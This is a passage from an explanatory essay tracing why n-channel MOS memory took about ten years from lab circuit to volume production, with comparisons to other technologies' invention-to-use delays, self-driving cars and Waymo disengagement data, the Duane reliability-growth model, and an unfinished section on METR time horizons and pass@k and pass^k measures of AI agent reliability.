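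### How much of the delay sodium explains

Research on these structures grew from five papers in 1960 to 181 in 1966, according to a 1967 bibliography cited by Bassett. MOS transistors dominated the Solid State Device Research Conference in 1964 and 1965. Companies bought one another's devices to test or take apart, and people who changed jobs took knowledge with them. Wanlass took the electron-beam method with him when he left Fairchild for General Microelectronics in December 1963, and EEJournal reports that he had a working MOS transistor there by May 1964.

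Schlegel reported in 1965 that the behavior of alkali ions was fairly well established, but that the effects of water and hydrogen remained a problem. In 1967, George Warfield of Princeton University introduced a special journal issue by writing that the field had left its "black magic phase" and reached technological and scientific maturity. He had good reason to think so, since researchers had recently still been guessing at the cause of the drift. But progress in research did not guarantee reliable manufacturing, and Fairchild itself still struggled to make stable devices consistently.

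Researchers identified sodium in 1963, about four years after the first MOS transistor and nine years before the n-channel memory chips of 1972. They spent only part of those four years looking for it. EEJournal's *A Brief History of the MOS transistor, Part 2* reports that Fairchild had no MOS transistors in development before Wanlass arrived, because no customers were asking for them. Snow's breakthrough came only fourteen months after Wanlass's arrival.

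The news took longer to reach everyone else. Fairchild's main paper on ion movement appeared in 1965, and Kuper wrote in March 1967 that the role of impurities, chiefly sodium, had become clear "within the last two years". Even if the discovery is dated to 1965, the memory chips came seven years later.

Good laboratory devices existed in 1960, but commercial ones took more than five years to follow, and Snow and Deal blamed drift for most of that delay. Their explanation is plausible for MOS transistors in general, and the slow work of controlling sodium may account for some of the years that followed. But drift can't explain all of the n-channel delay. If Riezenman's order of events is right, Wanlass already knew how to make stable gates when he built his n-channel transistors in 1963, and they still conducted at zero gate voltage.

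## Why volume n-channel chips still took until 1972

In 1964 RCA began selling an n-channel transistor, the 3N98, for amplifying signals. General Microelectronics and Fairchild entered the market that year with p-channel transistors for logic and switching, according to the Computer History Museum. This difference in use is consistent with the physics, since an amplifier can tolerate a depletion-mode transistor, which conducts at zero gate voltage. Another RCA n-channel transistor, the 3N128, was a depletion-mode device for radio circuits at up to 250 megahertz, according to Radiomuseum's *3N128*. The 3N98 may well have been depletion-mode too.

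It took until 1972 for factories to be able to make, in volume, a chip with thousands of n-channel transistors that were all off at zero gate voltage and likely to stay that way.

### What each date means

Small chips with n-channel transistors that were off at zero volts were on sale by 1968. These were CMOS chips, which connect p-channel and n-channel transistors in pairs, as Wanlass and his manager C. T. Sah had proposed in 1963. A signal that turns one transistor of a pair on turns the other off, so almost no current flows except while the circuit is switching. An n-channel transistor that conducts at zero volts would let current flow at other times too, so Wanlass had to apply an extra voltage to the silicon body. According to the Computer History Museum's *1963*, RCA took up the idea, starting with circuits for an Air Force computer in 1965. In 1968 RCA demonstrated a 288-bit CMOS memory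 and introduced the first of its CD4000 logic chips.

CMOS made the threshold problem easier. To put n-channel and p-channel transistors on one n-type wafer, a manufacturer diffuses boron into parts of it, making p-type regions for the n-channel transistors. These regions need more boron than the phosphorus already there, so they are heavily doped, which raises the n-channel threshold. In the earlier worked example, going from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ doping atoms per cubic centimeter raises the clean-oxide threshold from +0.59 to about +2.6 volts. But heavier doping also adds capacitance at the source and drain, which slows the circuit. The first large markets for CMOS were digital watches and portable instruments, where speed mattered little.

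Also in 1968, the Japanese company NEC developed a 144-bit memory with six enhancement-mode n-channel transistors per bit. It went into the DIPS-1, a large computer belonging to Japan's national telephone company, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Beginnings of MOS memory* (2019). In 1970, the American company Cogar described a 1,024-bit n-channel memory chip, and by then Hewlett-Packard was making working n-channel chips for its desktop calculators.

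IBM (1972) reported in its staff newsletter that two new computers, announced on August 2, 1972, would use memory chips holding 1,024 bits each. The company had already made more than a billion bits of this memory, or nearly a million chips' worth, and had recorded thousands of hours of system tests. The newsletter doesn't specify the transistors' polarity, but Critchlow (1999), one of the engineers who developed the technology, describes it in *MOSFET Scaling* as n-channel, with six transistors per bit. In the same year, Intel (1972) brought out the 2102, a 1,024-bit memory that was its first n-channel product and the first to run on 5 volts.

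| Date | Device | Standard it met |
|---|---|---|
| 1959–60 | Bell Labs' MOS transistor (p-channel in Kahng's patent) | One transistor works in a laboratory |
| 1962 | RCA's 16-transistor n-channel circuit | Several n-channel transistors work on one piece of silicon |
| 1963 | Wanlass's CMOS circuit at Fairchild | N-channel transistors switch off with an extra voltage on the body |
| 1964 | RCA's 3N98 | Customers can buy a single n-channel transistor for amplifying |
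| 1968 | RCA's first CD4000 CMOS chips | Customers can buy small logic chips whose n-channel transistors switch off |
| 1968 | NEC's 144-bit memory | An all-n-channel memory chip works well enough to go into a large computer |
| 1972 | IBM's 1,024-bit memory | A manufacturer relies on n-channel chips, in volume, in its own computers |
| 1972 | Intel's 2102 | Customers can buy a 1,024-bit n-channel memory chip |
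| 1974 | Intel's 8080 | Customers can buy a fast n-channel processor on a single chip |

A single amplifying transistor took two years from RCA's 1962 circuit, small chips whose transistors switched off properly took six, and dense memory chips in volume took ten.

The last of these standards was very strict. The larger version of IBM's Model 158 had 2 million bytes of main memory. With 1,024 bits per chip and six transistors per bit, that memory required about 16,000 chips and 100 million transistors. General Microelectronics' first MOS chip, in 1964, had 120 transistors. If each transistor had a 1 in 200 chance of being faulty, slightly more than half of General Microelectronics' chips would work, but practically none of IBM's would. For half of IBM's chips to work, no more than about one transistor in 9,000 could be faulty.

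### Raising the threshold

Controlling sodium did not remove the fixed oxide charge. If all 5 × 10¹¹ charges per square centimeter in the worked example are fixed, the n-channel threshold is −4.05 volts. Engineers had several ways to raise the threshold above zero.

One was to cut the silicon along a different plane of the crystal, which changes how the atoms are arranged at the wafer's surface. Early manufacturers usually cut along the (111) plane. A surface cut along the (100) plane has fewer bonds for the oxide to leave incomplete, and typically has about a third as much fixed charge. In the example, this reduces the shift from 4.64 to 1.55 volts and leaves the threshold at −0.96 volts. Bassett, in The Electrochemical Society Interface, credits IBM with demonstrating the advantages of (100) silicon for MOS devices. Electrons also move faster along this surface, but holes move more slowly,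 so p-channel manufacturers had less to gain from using it.

The transistor in the example still conducts at zero, and body bias can fix that. A negative voltage on the p-type body pushes the holes further from the surface, exposing more negatively charged boron atoms. The gate then has to balance this extra charge before electrons can form a channel. With a bias of V volts, the depletion term in the threshold, 0.81 volts in the example, becomes

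0.81 × √((0.58 + V) / 0.58)

where 0.58 is the band bending. A bias of 5 volts raises this term to 2.51 volts and the threshold to +0.74 volts. Because of the square root, each extra volt of bias does less than the one before. On the (111) wafer, with its threshold of −4.05 volts, a designer would need about 20 volts of bias just to reach zero. Body bias therefore became practical only once other improvements had removed most of the charge.

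Body bias also prevented leakage between neighboring transistors on a chip, a problem that single transistors don't have. Metal wires run over a thick oxide between the transistors, and each wire can act as the gate of an unwanted transistor. Oxide charge shifts the threshold more there because the shift grows with oxide thickness. With an oxide 1,000 nanometers thick and the same charge per square centimeter as on the (100) wafer, the unwanted transistor's threshold would be about −3.9 volts, so current would leak all the time. The 5-volt bias raises that threshold to about +4.6 volts. This is one reason RCA could sell a single n-channel transistor years before anyone could sell a dense n-channel chip.

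*IGFET circuit performance* (Cheroff, Critchlow and colleagues at IBM, 1969) presented the low n-channel threshold as an advantage, because a designer could use body bias to raise it to the value the circuit needed. The paper also listed lower capacitance in the source and drain junctions and higher thresholds under the thick oxide as advantages. Mobility was 2 to 3.4 times that of p-channel transistors, depending on the crystal plane and the doping.

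Hewlett-Packard's experience shows how much cleaner the process still had to be. Engineers at its plant in Loveland, Colorado, read an IBM paper on n-channel chips in 1969 and decided to make their own. EEJournal's *A Brief History of the MOS transistor, Part 7* recounts that none of the transistors in their first attempt worked. Tom Ligon, one of the engineers, concluded that the process had to be at least ten times cleaner than the one for bipolar transistors, because ions from the etching chemicals were getting into the gate oxide. Better cleaning produced working devices, but sodium still caused trouble in manufacturing. Tom Haswell solved this with purer materials, especially aluminum, and with body bias, which raised the threshold enough to tolerate the drift from the remaining sodium. In the example, doubling the bias to 10 volts raises the threshold by nearly another volt.

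Silicon gates helped because they can be made before the source and drain. Aluminum melts too easily to survive the hot steps that form them, so an aluminum gate has to go on afterwards. A silicon gate covers the gate oxide early and shields it from later contamination. It then serves as the mask for doping the source and drain, which line up with its edges automatically. This alignment allows smaller transistors with less unwanted capacitance. A gate of n-type silicon has almost the same work function as an aluminum one, so it lowers the n-channel threshold by only about 0.05 volts.

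Some companies first tried to stabilize n-channel transistors by using silicon nitride or aluminum oxide in the gate insulator, according to *SiゲートNチャネルMOS技術の開発* (1974), an article in Hitachi's technical journal. These films were themselves unstable, and none of the attempts reached mass production. Hitachi did reach mass production with a silicon-gate process, and by 1974 it was making 4,096-bit n-channel memories. But silicon gates weren't essential. *Two dies in one package* (2021), a teardown of an early read-only memory, describes n-channel transistors with metal gates that were off at zero volts.

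Ion implantation came into wide use too late to explain the 1972 date, though it made later n-channel chips much easier to design. The manufacturer fires boron ions into the silicon beneath the gate, where they add negative charge. If the ions all lie close to the surface, the threshold rises by their total charge divided by the oxide capacitance. In the example, about 1.8 × 10¹¹ boron atoms per square centimeter would have the same effect as the 5-volt body bias. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM stressed in a 1974 paper, reprinted in the National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), that implantation can introduce such low concentrations accurately. Implantation also allows a lightly doped body, which makes the threshold less sensitive to changes in body bias. The Intel 8080 of 1974 still required a separate −5-volt supply for its body.

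### Factories and customers

Fairchild's researchers published much of the science of stable MOS transistors, but its development groups and its factory in Mountain View struggled to reproduce the research laboratory's results. Bassett adds that this would have been a serious problem if Fairchild had had any MOS products that people wanted. By 1968 it had developed memory, arithmetic, calculator and customizable logic chips, but had found no significant customers for any of them. *13 Sextillion & Counting* (Laws, 2018) quotes Gordon Moore, who attributed Fairchild's small role in the MOS market mainly to its great success with bipolar circuits. Managers had little reason to move people from bipolar circuits, which sold well, to MOS chips, which didn't.

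General Microelectronics had the opposite problem, because it won a customer before it could make the product. Its first chip was a 20-bit memory, and its next big project was an electronic calculator for the Victor Comptometer company. The calculator used 23 custom chips, according to the Computer History Museum's *1964*, and each held hundreds of components, according to EEJournal. Wanlass, who later said "they were pushing too fast, too soon," saw that the company wasn't capable of the work and left in December 1964. The project fell behind, the company ran into money problems, and Philco-Ford bought it in 1966 and dropped the calculator two years later. The chips were p-channel, so even the easier polarity was still hard to manufacture in the mid-1960s.

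P-channel chips then improved enough to take the markets that suited them. A calculator has to be small and use little power, but it doesn't have to be fast. In 1969 the Japanese company Sharp ordered $30 million of p-channel calculator chips from Rockwell, the largest MOS order up to then, according to *Reverse-engineering the clock chip in the first MOS calculator* (2020). N-channel chips would have been faster, but Sharp didn't need the speed. Customers who did could buy bipolar chips, which were faster than either kind of MOS. A company considering n-channel chips in the 1960s therefore needed a product that would be too slow with p-channel transistors and too bulky or expensive with bipolar ones.

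Computer memory turned out to be that product. IBM made most of its money from large computers and wanted the fastest transistors available. In October 1965 its Corporate Technical Committee told the research division to stop working on MOS technology. The division refused, and the committee couldn't enforce the order. The hostility pushed the researchers to find a use that the rest of IBM would accept, and in 1966 they turned to memory, where cost mattered as well as speed. In 1968 Edward Davis, the manager responsible for new memories, decided that all IBM computers would eventually use semiconductor main memory. He chose MOS for the long run because it fit three times as many bits into the same area as bipolar technology.

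The work was slow even after that decision. Critchlow's group transferred its n-channel process to IBM's manufacturing division in 1967 and 1968. Chips with 512 bits were running in test computers in 1969, and by 1970 IBM was well into preparing 1,024-bit and 2,048-bit chips for large-scale manufacture. The transfer involved thousands of people at five sites. IBM based it at a plant in Burlington, Vermont, that was new to semiconductors, rather than the one run by bipolar engineers. After the new computers came out, IBM quickly became the world's largest maker of semiconductor memory, as the Computer History Museum's *MOS DRAMs Replace Magnetic Core Arrays* records.

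Moore and Robert Noyce left Fairchild in 1968 to found Intel, which entered the same market. They chose memory because customers would buy it in large quantities and it took little design work. Intel had no research laboratory, so it avoided Fairchild's problem of moving a process from laboratory to factory. Its first big success was the 1103, a p-channel memory chip released in October 1970 that held 1,024 bits. The Computer History Museum's *1970* gives its price as one cent per bit, low enough to compete with magnetic memory.

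The 1103 was awkward to use. Finn (1972) explains in *All-Semiconductor Memory System Includes Read-Only and Read/Write Chips* that Hewlett-Packard's calculators had to supply it with 16-volt signals, amplify its output, and refresh every cell at least every two milliseconds to keep its data. In *Electronics* (1973), Intel's Mike Markkula joked about customers, "They hate it, but they use it." Hewlett-Packard could find no suitable chips on the market for the calculator's permanent memory, so it used its own n-channel chips, which could connect directly to the calculator's standard 5-volt bipolar circuits. Critchlow writes that most companies making p-channel chips changed to n-channel in the early 1970s for higher performance, when customers were also pressing for 5-volt chips. By then the 1103 had shown that people would buy MOS memory, so a market already existed for an n-channel version.

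Bassett concludes that the research of the 1960s was "necessary, but not sufficient" for the success of MOS technology. MOS also needed products that could exploit its advantages, and organizations whose established bipolar business didn't hold it back. To forecast that success, an engineer in 1962 who knew everything about oxide charge would still have had to guess that IBM would give up magnetic memory in 1968. Laws reports that RCA's Tom Stanley recalled the laboratory thinking in 1960 that MOS transistors might suit pocket calculators but would never threaten bipolar ones. The prediction about calculators was good, but the one about bipolar transistors was badly wrong, even though the laboratory was judging the same device in both cases.

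### Dividing up the ten years

The best available way to estimate how long n-channel's own difficulties delayed it is to compare when each polarity reached the same standard. Memory chips with 1,024 bits were on the market in p-channel form in 1970 and in n-channel form in 1972, two years later. For small commercial chips the gap was four years, from General Microelectronics' p-channel memory of 1964 to RCA's CMOS chips of 1968. So n-channel's own difficulties account for about two to four of the ten years between 1962 and 1972. In the other six to eight years, MOS chips of either polarity weren't ready or weren't wanted.

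This estimate is rough because the two polarities affected each other's development. P-channel chips drew customers and engineers who might otherwise have gone to n-channel, which would have lengthened the gap. But their sales also paid for cleaner factories and opened the memory market, which would have shortened it. Some of the gap may also reflect what companies preferred to make rather than what they could make.

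The decade also divides roughly into three periods. In the first three years, to 1965, researchers identified sodium as the main cause of drift, and the finding spread through the industry. For about the next three years, no large American company committed itself to n-channel memory, although the main cause of drift was known. IBM, which had a guaranteed customer and almost unlimited staff, then needed four years, from 1968 to 1972, to turn a process that worked in its research division into a product.

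NEC's chip suggests that those three years were partly due to a lack of determination. It came out of a government-funded computer project that began in 1966, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, and NEC had a working n-channel memory two years later. But that memory held only 144 bits, and a government project could accept costs that a company selling chips commercially couldn't. Hewlett-Packard started in 1969 with a clear use in mind and had working chips by 1970, but it started late enough to benefit from what IBM and Fairchild had learned. Neither case proves that a determined company could have sold a 1,024-bit n-channel chip in 1968.

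The delay caused by organizational failures is even harder to estimate. IBM's order to stop work probably caused little delay, since the researchers ignored it, and it may have helped by pushing them toward memory. Laws writes that the failure of the Victor calculator delayed MOS technology for several years. Yet General Instrument, where Wanlass went next, was demonstrating a chip with a couple of thousand transistors by August 1966, so the failure didn't stop the field. The calculator also failed largely because the chips were unreliable and hard to make, so counting it as a separate cause would count the same technical problems twice. Fairchild's technical and organizational problems are also hard to separate, since poor stability may have put off customers, and the lack of customers gave the company less reason to improve stability.

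## How well first demonstrations predict dates in other technologies

The n-channel transistor took ten years to go from a laboratory circuit to mass-produced memory chips. One case can't show whether ten years is typical, or whether a typical delay exists. Economists and marketing researchers have collected dates for dozens of other technologies, and the delays they found range from less than a year to 79 years.

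### Delays between invention and use

Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, listed 35 products and processes, from the spinning jenny to xerography. He measured the delay from when someone first conceived each one in roughly its commercial form to its first commercial use or sale. The average delay was 13.6 years. Freon refrigerants took one year and the fluorescent lamp took 79.

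A few very long delays pull that average up. The median is 8 years, and 27 of the 35 inventions took less time than the average. A prediction of 8 years for every invention would have been right to within a factor of two (4 to 16 years) for 24 of them. Five arrived sooner and six later, including three that took more than half a century. A real forecaster would not have known the median in advance, or that every invention would succeed.

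The times from invention to market don't follow a bell curve, although Enos theorized that they should if bringing an invention to market means completing many independent steps, one after another. The standard deviation is 16.3 years, larger than the average, and a bell curve with those figures would put a fifth of the products on sale before they were invented.

The range is narrower within a single industry. Enos also studied nine processes for making gasoline from heavier oils, and their delays ran from 3 to 24 years. Both extremes come from the Burton process, which Standard Oil of Indiana first used in 1913. That was 24 years after two English chemists patented the general idea and 3 years after Burton worked out a practical version.

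The fluorescent lamp is an even more extreme case. Enos counted from the French physicist Becquerel's work in 1859 to the first sales in 1938, a delay of 79 years. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, also put the launch in 1938 but counted from the last patent before it, which they dated to 1934, so their delay was only 4 years. By comparison, the starting date for n-channel transistors is uncertain by only three years.

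Kohli and colleagues measured how long 32 consumer durables sold in the United States took to reach substantial sales. The median was 7 years. The electric knife took no time and the dishwasher 23 years.

Other researchers have looked at what happens after the first sale. Agarwal and Bayus (2002), in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, studied 30 consumer and industrial innovations spanning about 150 years. Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007), in *Creating Growth in New Markets*, list 30 markets, apparently the same ones, with the years when each had only negligible sales. Personal computers first went on sale in 1974 and took off eight years later, in 1982. Compact disc players took off after two years and electric blankets after 37.

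In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) followed 13 technologies from the first laboratory prototype to widespread use, which they defined as a fifth of the peak number in use (or of peak capacity, for power generation). The LCD television was the quickest, at 20 years, and the car was the slowest, at 69.

| Study | Sample | Counted from | Counted to | Median, years | Range, years |
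|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enos | 35 products and processes | Idea in roughly commercial form | First commercial use or sale | 8 | 1–79 |
| Kohli and colleagues | 32 consumer durables | Last patent before launch | First substantial sales | 7 | 0–23 |
| Bayus and colleagues | 30 new markets | First sale | Sales take-off | 10 | 2–37 |
| Gross and colleagues | 13 energy and consumer technologies | First laboratory prototype | A fifth of peak use | 32 | 20–69 |

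These studies all measured sales or use, not dependability. Sales and use depend on price, fashion and competition as well as on whether the product works. Enos's endpoint, first sale, is an especially weak sign of dependability, since a product can go on sale while it is still quite bad. By that standard n-channel transistors took only two years, from RCA's circuit of 1962 to its amplifying transistor of 1964. Enos recognized the problem, and found that improvements made to the gasoline processes after their first commercial use mattered as much as the original innovations.

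The studies suggest that the wait varies with the type of product and with whether the same firm stays in the lead. Power generation took a median of 43 years in Gross and colleagues' sample, compared with 27 for the other products. One plausible reason is that power stations last for decades, so utilities seldom need to replace them. *Innovations' Origins* (Golder, Shacham and Mitra, 2009) traced 29 radical innovations from first concept to mass market, which took at least 50 years on average. A stage of development lasted longer when one firm led at its start and another at its end. Such changes were common, and 76 percent of the firms that first commercialized an innovation failed to launch it in the broader market. MOS transistors had a similar history, with Bell Labs dropping out early and IBM and Intel arriving late.

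Later events are more informative than the first success. In Kohli and colleagues' data, the wait for substantial sales correlated at 0.68 with the further wait for peak sales. Adding the first wait to a forecast that already used the product category, launch year and early sales cut the average error from 33 percent to 26 percent. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?* reports that in every market Agarwal and Bayus studied, the number of competing firms rose before sales did. Both signs appear only once a product is on the market, so they can't help someone who has just seen a prototype work for the first time.

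### The technologies missing from the lists

Every product in these samples succeeded. Kohli and colleagues explain that data on failures are harder to get and that managers launching a product assume it will succeed. Gross and colleagues left out failed technologies mainly because they needed good data and examples that policymakers would recognize. These choices are reasonable for studying how products succeed, but they make the results a poor guide to what will follow a new demonstration.

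Suppose that of 100 inventions, 40 take ten years to become dependable, 20 take thirty years, and 40 never become dependable. A study of only the 60 successes would show that two-thirds became dependable within ten years, but a new invention of the same kind has only a 40 percent chance of doing so.

To avoid this problem, researchers have to pick the inventions before they know the outcomes. Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis did this for medicine in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003). They took 101 articles published between 1979 and 1983 in leading basic science journals that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. By October 2002, about twenty years later, 27 of the 101 had led to at least one published randomized trial, and 19 of those 27 had at least one favorable result. Five of the 101 had led to a licensed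 treatment. Only one was in wide use, which Ioannidis confirms in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (2006).

*The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, a review of delays in medical research, includes a 2008 study with the same lead researcher that worked backwards from highly cited treatments to the first description of each. The median delay was 24 years. That figure covers only findings that led to highly cited treatments, so it doesn't imply that half of today's promising findings will become established treatments within 24 years. The forward-looking study suggests that the great majority never will.

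The 5 percent licensing rate doesn't apply to other fields. A promising result in a basic science journal is much further from use than a working transistor is, and few industries test their products as strictly as medicine does. Two of the study's results may still apply more widely. Findings that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years were unlikely ever to do so, and findings with an author from industry reached human trials about eight times as fast. Companies may have sped up the work, or they may have been good at choosing which findings to back.

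Leaving out inventions that have not yet succeeded can also make progress falsely appear to be speeding up. A study published in 2018 can include a product invented in 1998 only if it succeeded within twenty years, so the recent inventions in the study are bound to look quick. Gross and colleagues noticed that the newer products in their sample had generally arrived faster, but cautioned that this needed to be confirmed with a larger sample spread more evenly over time. Kohli and colleagues found almost no relationship between a product's launch year and how long it took to reach substantial sales.

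### A fast transistor and a slow car

John Bardeen and Walter Brattain demonstrated the point-contact transistor at Bell Labs in December 1947. They pressed two gold contacts onto germanium, and a small current through one contact controlled a larger current through the other. Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing company, was producing the device in quantity by 1951, and the telephone network began using it in switching equipment the next year.

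The first transistor had delicate contacts, and two transistors of the same design could behave quite differently. But AT&T owned the laboratory, the factory and the network, so it didn't need to find an outside customer. Engineers already had uses for an amplifier smaller and cooler than a vacuum tube, and they could discard the bad transistors. MOS transistors came out of the same laboratory twelve years later, and the only one of these advantages they had was that engineers could discard the bad ones.

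By the end of the 1950s, the junction transistor, a sturdier design that Bell Labs announced in 1951, had largely replaced the point-contact transistor that Bardeen and Brattain demonstrated in 1947. Someone who predicted then that transistors would soon be in use would have been right, even though the demonstrated design did not last.

Self-driving cars took much longer. In July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2 percent. They worked the accelerator and brakes throughout. At a steady speed, the remaining 1.8 percent is about one minute of every hour, and a person has to be ready to steer at any time.

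In 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held a race for driverless vehicles over 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The task was much harder than the one nine years earlier, because the vehicles had to do everything themselves and had no lane markings to follow. The best one covered a little over seven miles, or 5 percent of the course, which made the technology look worse than it had before. Five vehicles finished a similar desert course in 2005, and six finished a 60-mile course with traffic in 2007. Google started its self-driving project in 2009 with engineers from these races, and the project later became the company Waymo.

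The forecasts from this period were too optimistic, though they came from people close to the work. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be using self-driving cars within five years. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel working in a ride service by 2021. In 2022 it stopped funding Argo AI, which was developing the software, and Argo closed. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla carried its first robotaxi passengers in June 2025, in a small part of Austin, with an employee in the front seat of each car.

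Brin had some evidence, since Google reported in August 2012 that its cars had driven 300,000 miles under computer control without an accident. But American drivers average roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, so an ordinary driver would have had a better than even chance of doing the same. The cars also had people on board to take over when necessary. The record was too short to show that the software was as safe as a human driver, let alone when it would be safe enough to drive alone.

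Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. That was 25 years after the drive to San Diego, 13 years after the last DARPA race, and 3 years after Brin's deadline. In San Francisco, where driving is harder, the service didn't open to everyone until June 2024. In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week across six metropolitan areas.

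By the end of September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo's own analysis, they had about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, and about 80 percent fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo had to report its crashes to federal regulators, which limits how much it could leave out. The distance is too short for a useful comparison of deaths, because human drivers would average only one or two deaths over that distance.

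### Predicting from a series of failure rates

A first success doesn't show how fast failures are becoming rarer. Estimating that requires measuring the failure rate repeatedly while engineers improve the system. In 1964, J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, published a simple model for doing this. Duane plotted the failure rates of aircraft generators, jet engines and other machines under development against their total hours of testing. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fell close to straight lines.

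A straight line on such a graph is a power law. If M is the mean time between failures, and T is all the test time accumulated so far, then

M = M₁ × (T / T₁)^α

where M₁ is the value measured at an earlier time T₁, and α is the growth exponent. Typical exponents are between about 0.3 and 0.6. The higher ones come from programs in which engineers trace each failure to its cause and fix it. If nobody fixes anything, α is zero, and more testing only measures the same failure rate more precisely.

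The model makes sense because frequent faults show up first. A fault that occurs once in 10 hours appears almost immediately, but one that occurs once in 10,000 hours takes about 10,000 hours of testing to appear, and engineers can't fix it until it does. Each improvement therefore requires more testing than the one before.

To make failures ten times rarer, total test time has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/α), which is 100 if the exponent α is 0.5 and about 2,150 if it is 0.3. Suppose a machine fails every 50 hours after 1,000 hours of testing, and its customers need it to run for 500 hours between failures. If α is 0.5, the engineers need a total of 100,000 test hours, which a hundred machines running day and night can supply in about six weeks. If α is 0.3, they need 2.15 million hours, which takes the same machines about two and a half years.

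A second tenfold improvement multiplies the test time by the same factor again, bringing it to 10,000 times the original at an exponent of 0.5 and 4.6 million times at 0.3. Small errors in the exponent therefore cause large errors in the forecast, so a forecaster needs a reasonably long series of measurements.

The model predicts how much testing is necessary, but not how long that testing will take. If total test time doubles every year, a hundredfold increase takes 6.6 years and a 2,150-fold increase takes 11. A product that people will use while it is still imperfect has a great advantage because its customers do much of the testing.

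Waymo's record in California is a fair test of the model. The state requires companies that test self-driving cars to report their mileage and their disengagements, which are times when the software failed or the test driver took over for safety. Duane's formula also works with miles in place of hours. Fitting it to the total mileage and total disengagements in Waymo's first two reports gives an exponent of 0.66. The last column of the table shows how many disengagements that curve predicts for each later year, given the miles Waymo actually drove.

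| Report | Miles driven | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Predicted disengagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 424,000 | 341 | 1,244 | – |
| 2016 | 636,000 | 124 | 5,128 | – |
| 2017 | 353,000 | 63 | 5,596 | 47 |
| 2018 | 1,272,000 | 114 | 11,154 | 124 |
| 2019 | 1,454,000 | 110 | 13,219 | 101 |
| 2020 | 629,000 | 21 | 29,945 | 36 |
| 2021 | 2,326,000 | 292 | 7,965 | 111 |

For 2017 to 2020, the curve predicts a total of 308 disengagements, and Waymo reported 308. The exact match is luck, because the predictions for individual years were off by as many as 16. Even so, two years of failure rates gave a good forecast of the next four. The 98.2 percent figure from 1995 could not have been used to make such a forecast, because it was a single measurement.

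Disengagements are an imperfect measure of safety. Companies have some freedom to decide which ones to report, and most would not have led to a crash. The curve also couldn't have given the date when Waymo would remove its drivers, because that depended on how rare the company and its regulators thought failures had to be. (For AI agents, the nearest thing to such a series is the time horizon, the length of task at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate.)

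### When the curve breaks

In 2021 Waymo reported 292 disengagements, more than two and a half times the predicted number. It was moving more of its testing into San Francisco, with a new car and new sensors. Duane's model assumes that engineers keep improving the same system under the same conditions. A new design can bring new faults, and a new city can expose old ones that rarely mattered before, so the earlier miles are only partly relevant. Either change could explain the jump, and the yearly totals aren't enough to separate their effects.

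A forecaster would have had the same trouble predicting when n-channel logic would be ready from the record of RCA's n-channel amplifying transistors. Thousands of hours in a radio without a failure don't show whether a transistor switches off at zero volts, as logic required.

The model also treats failures as separate events, but some happen together. On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and by the company's count they got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. With so many lights out, requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended the service.

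## Calculating the delay between occasional and dependable success in AI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task an AI agent can complete with 50 percent success and with 80 percent success. These lengths are called time horizons, and the gap between them and their growth rate give an estimate of the delay. For software tasks of a given length, success rates take roughly ten months to rise from 50 to 80 percent, and nearly three years to rise from 50 to 99 percent. Some evidence supports the ten-month estimate, but the three-year estimate is mostly extrapolation.

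### What an average score hides

Researchers use two measures to tell an agent that sometimes succeeds from one that always does. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

and an agent's result on a benchmark is the average over all the tasks.

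These measures separate the two agents from earlier that both scored 60 percent. With five attempts at every task, the agent with a 60 percent chance on each attempt has a pass@5 of 99 percent and a pass^5 of 8 percent, while the agent that always solves the same 60 percent of tasks gets 60 percent on both measures. Someone who can check the answers and keep a good one would prefer the inconsistent agent, but someone who has to act on every answer would prefer the consistent one and give it only the tasks it can do.

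Real agents fall somewhere in between. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. Of the tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its average success rate was 50 percent. The table compares it with two other agents that have the same average.

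| Agent with an average of 50 percent | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds half the time on every task | 97% | 3% |
| Like GPT-5: a third always, a third never, a third half the time | 66% | 34% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, never on the others | 50% | 50% |

GPT-5 was therefore far more consistent than a coin toss, though succeeding "every time" is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds. METR usually makes six attempts at each task, and an agent with a 90 percent chance of success on each attempt would pass all six more than half the time.

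### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires people with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and times them on its tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. Where METR has no usable times, it relies on an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that this was the case for 29 percent of the 228 tasks. AI agents attempt the same tasks, and software scores the results.

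METR then fits a curve to each agent's results. In its simplest form the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

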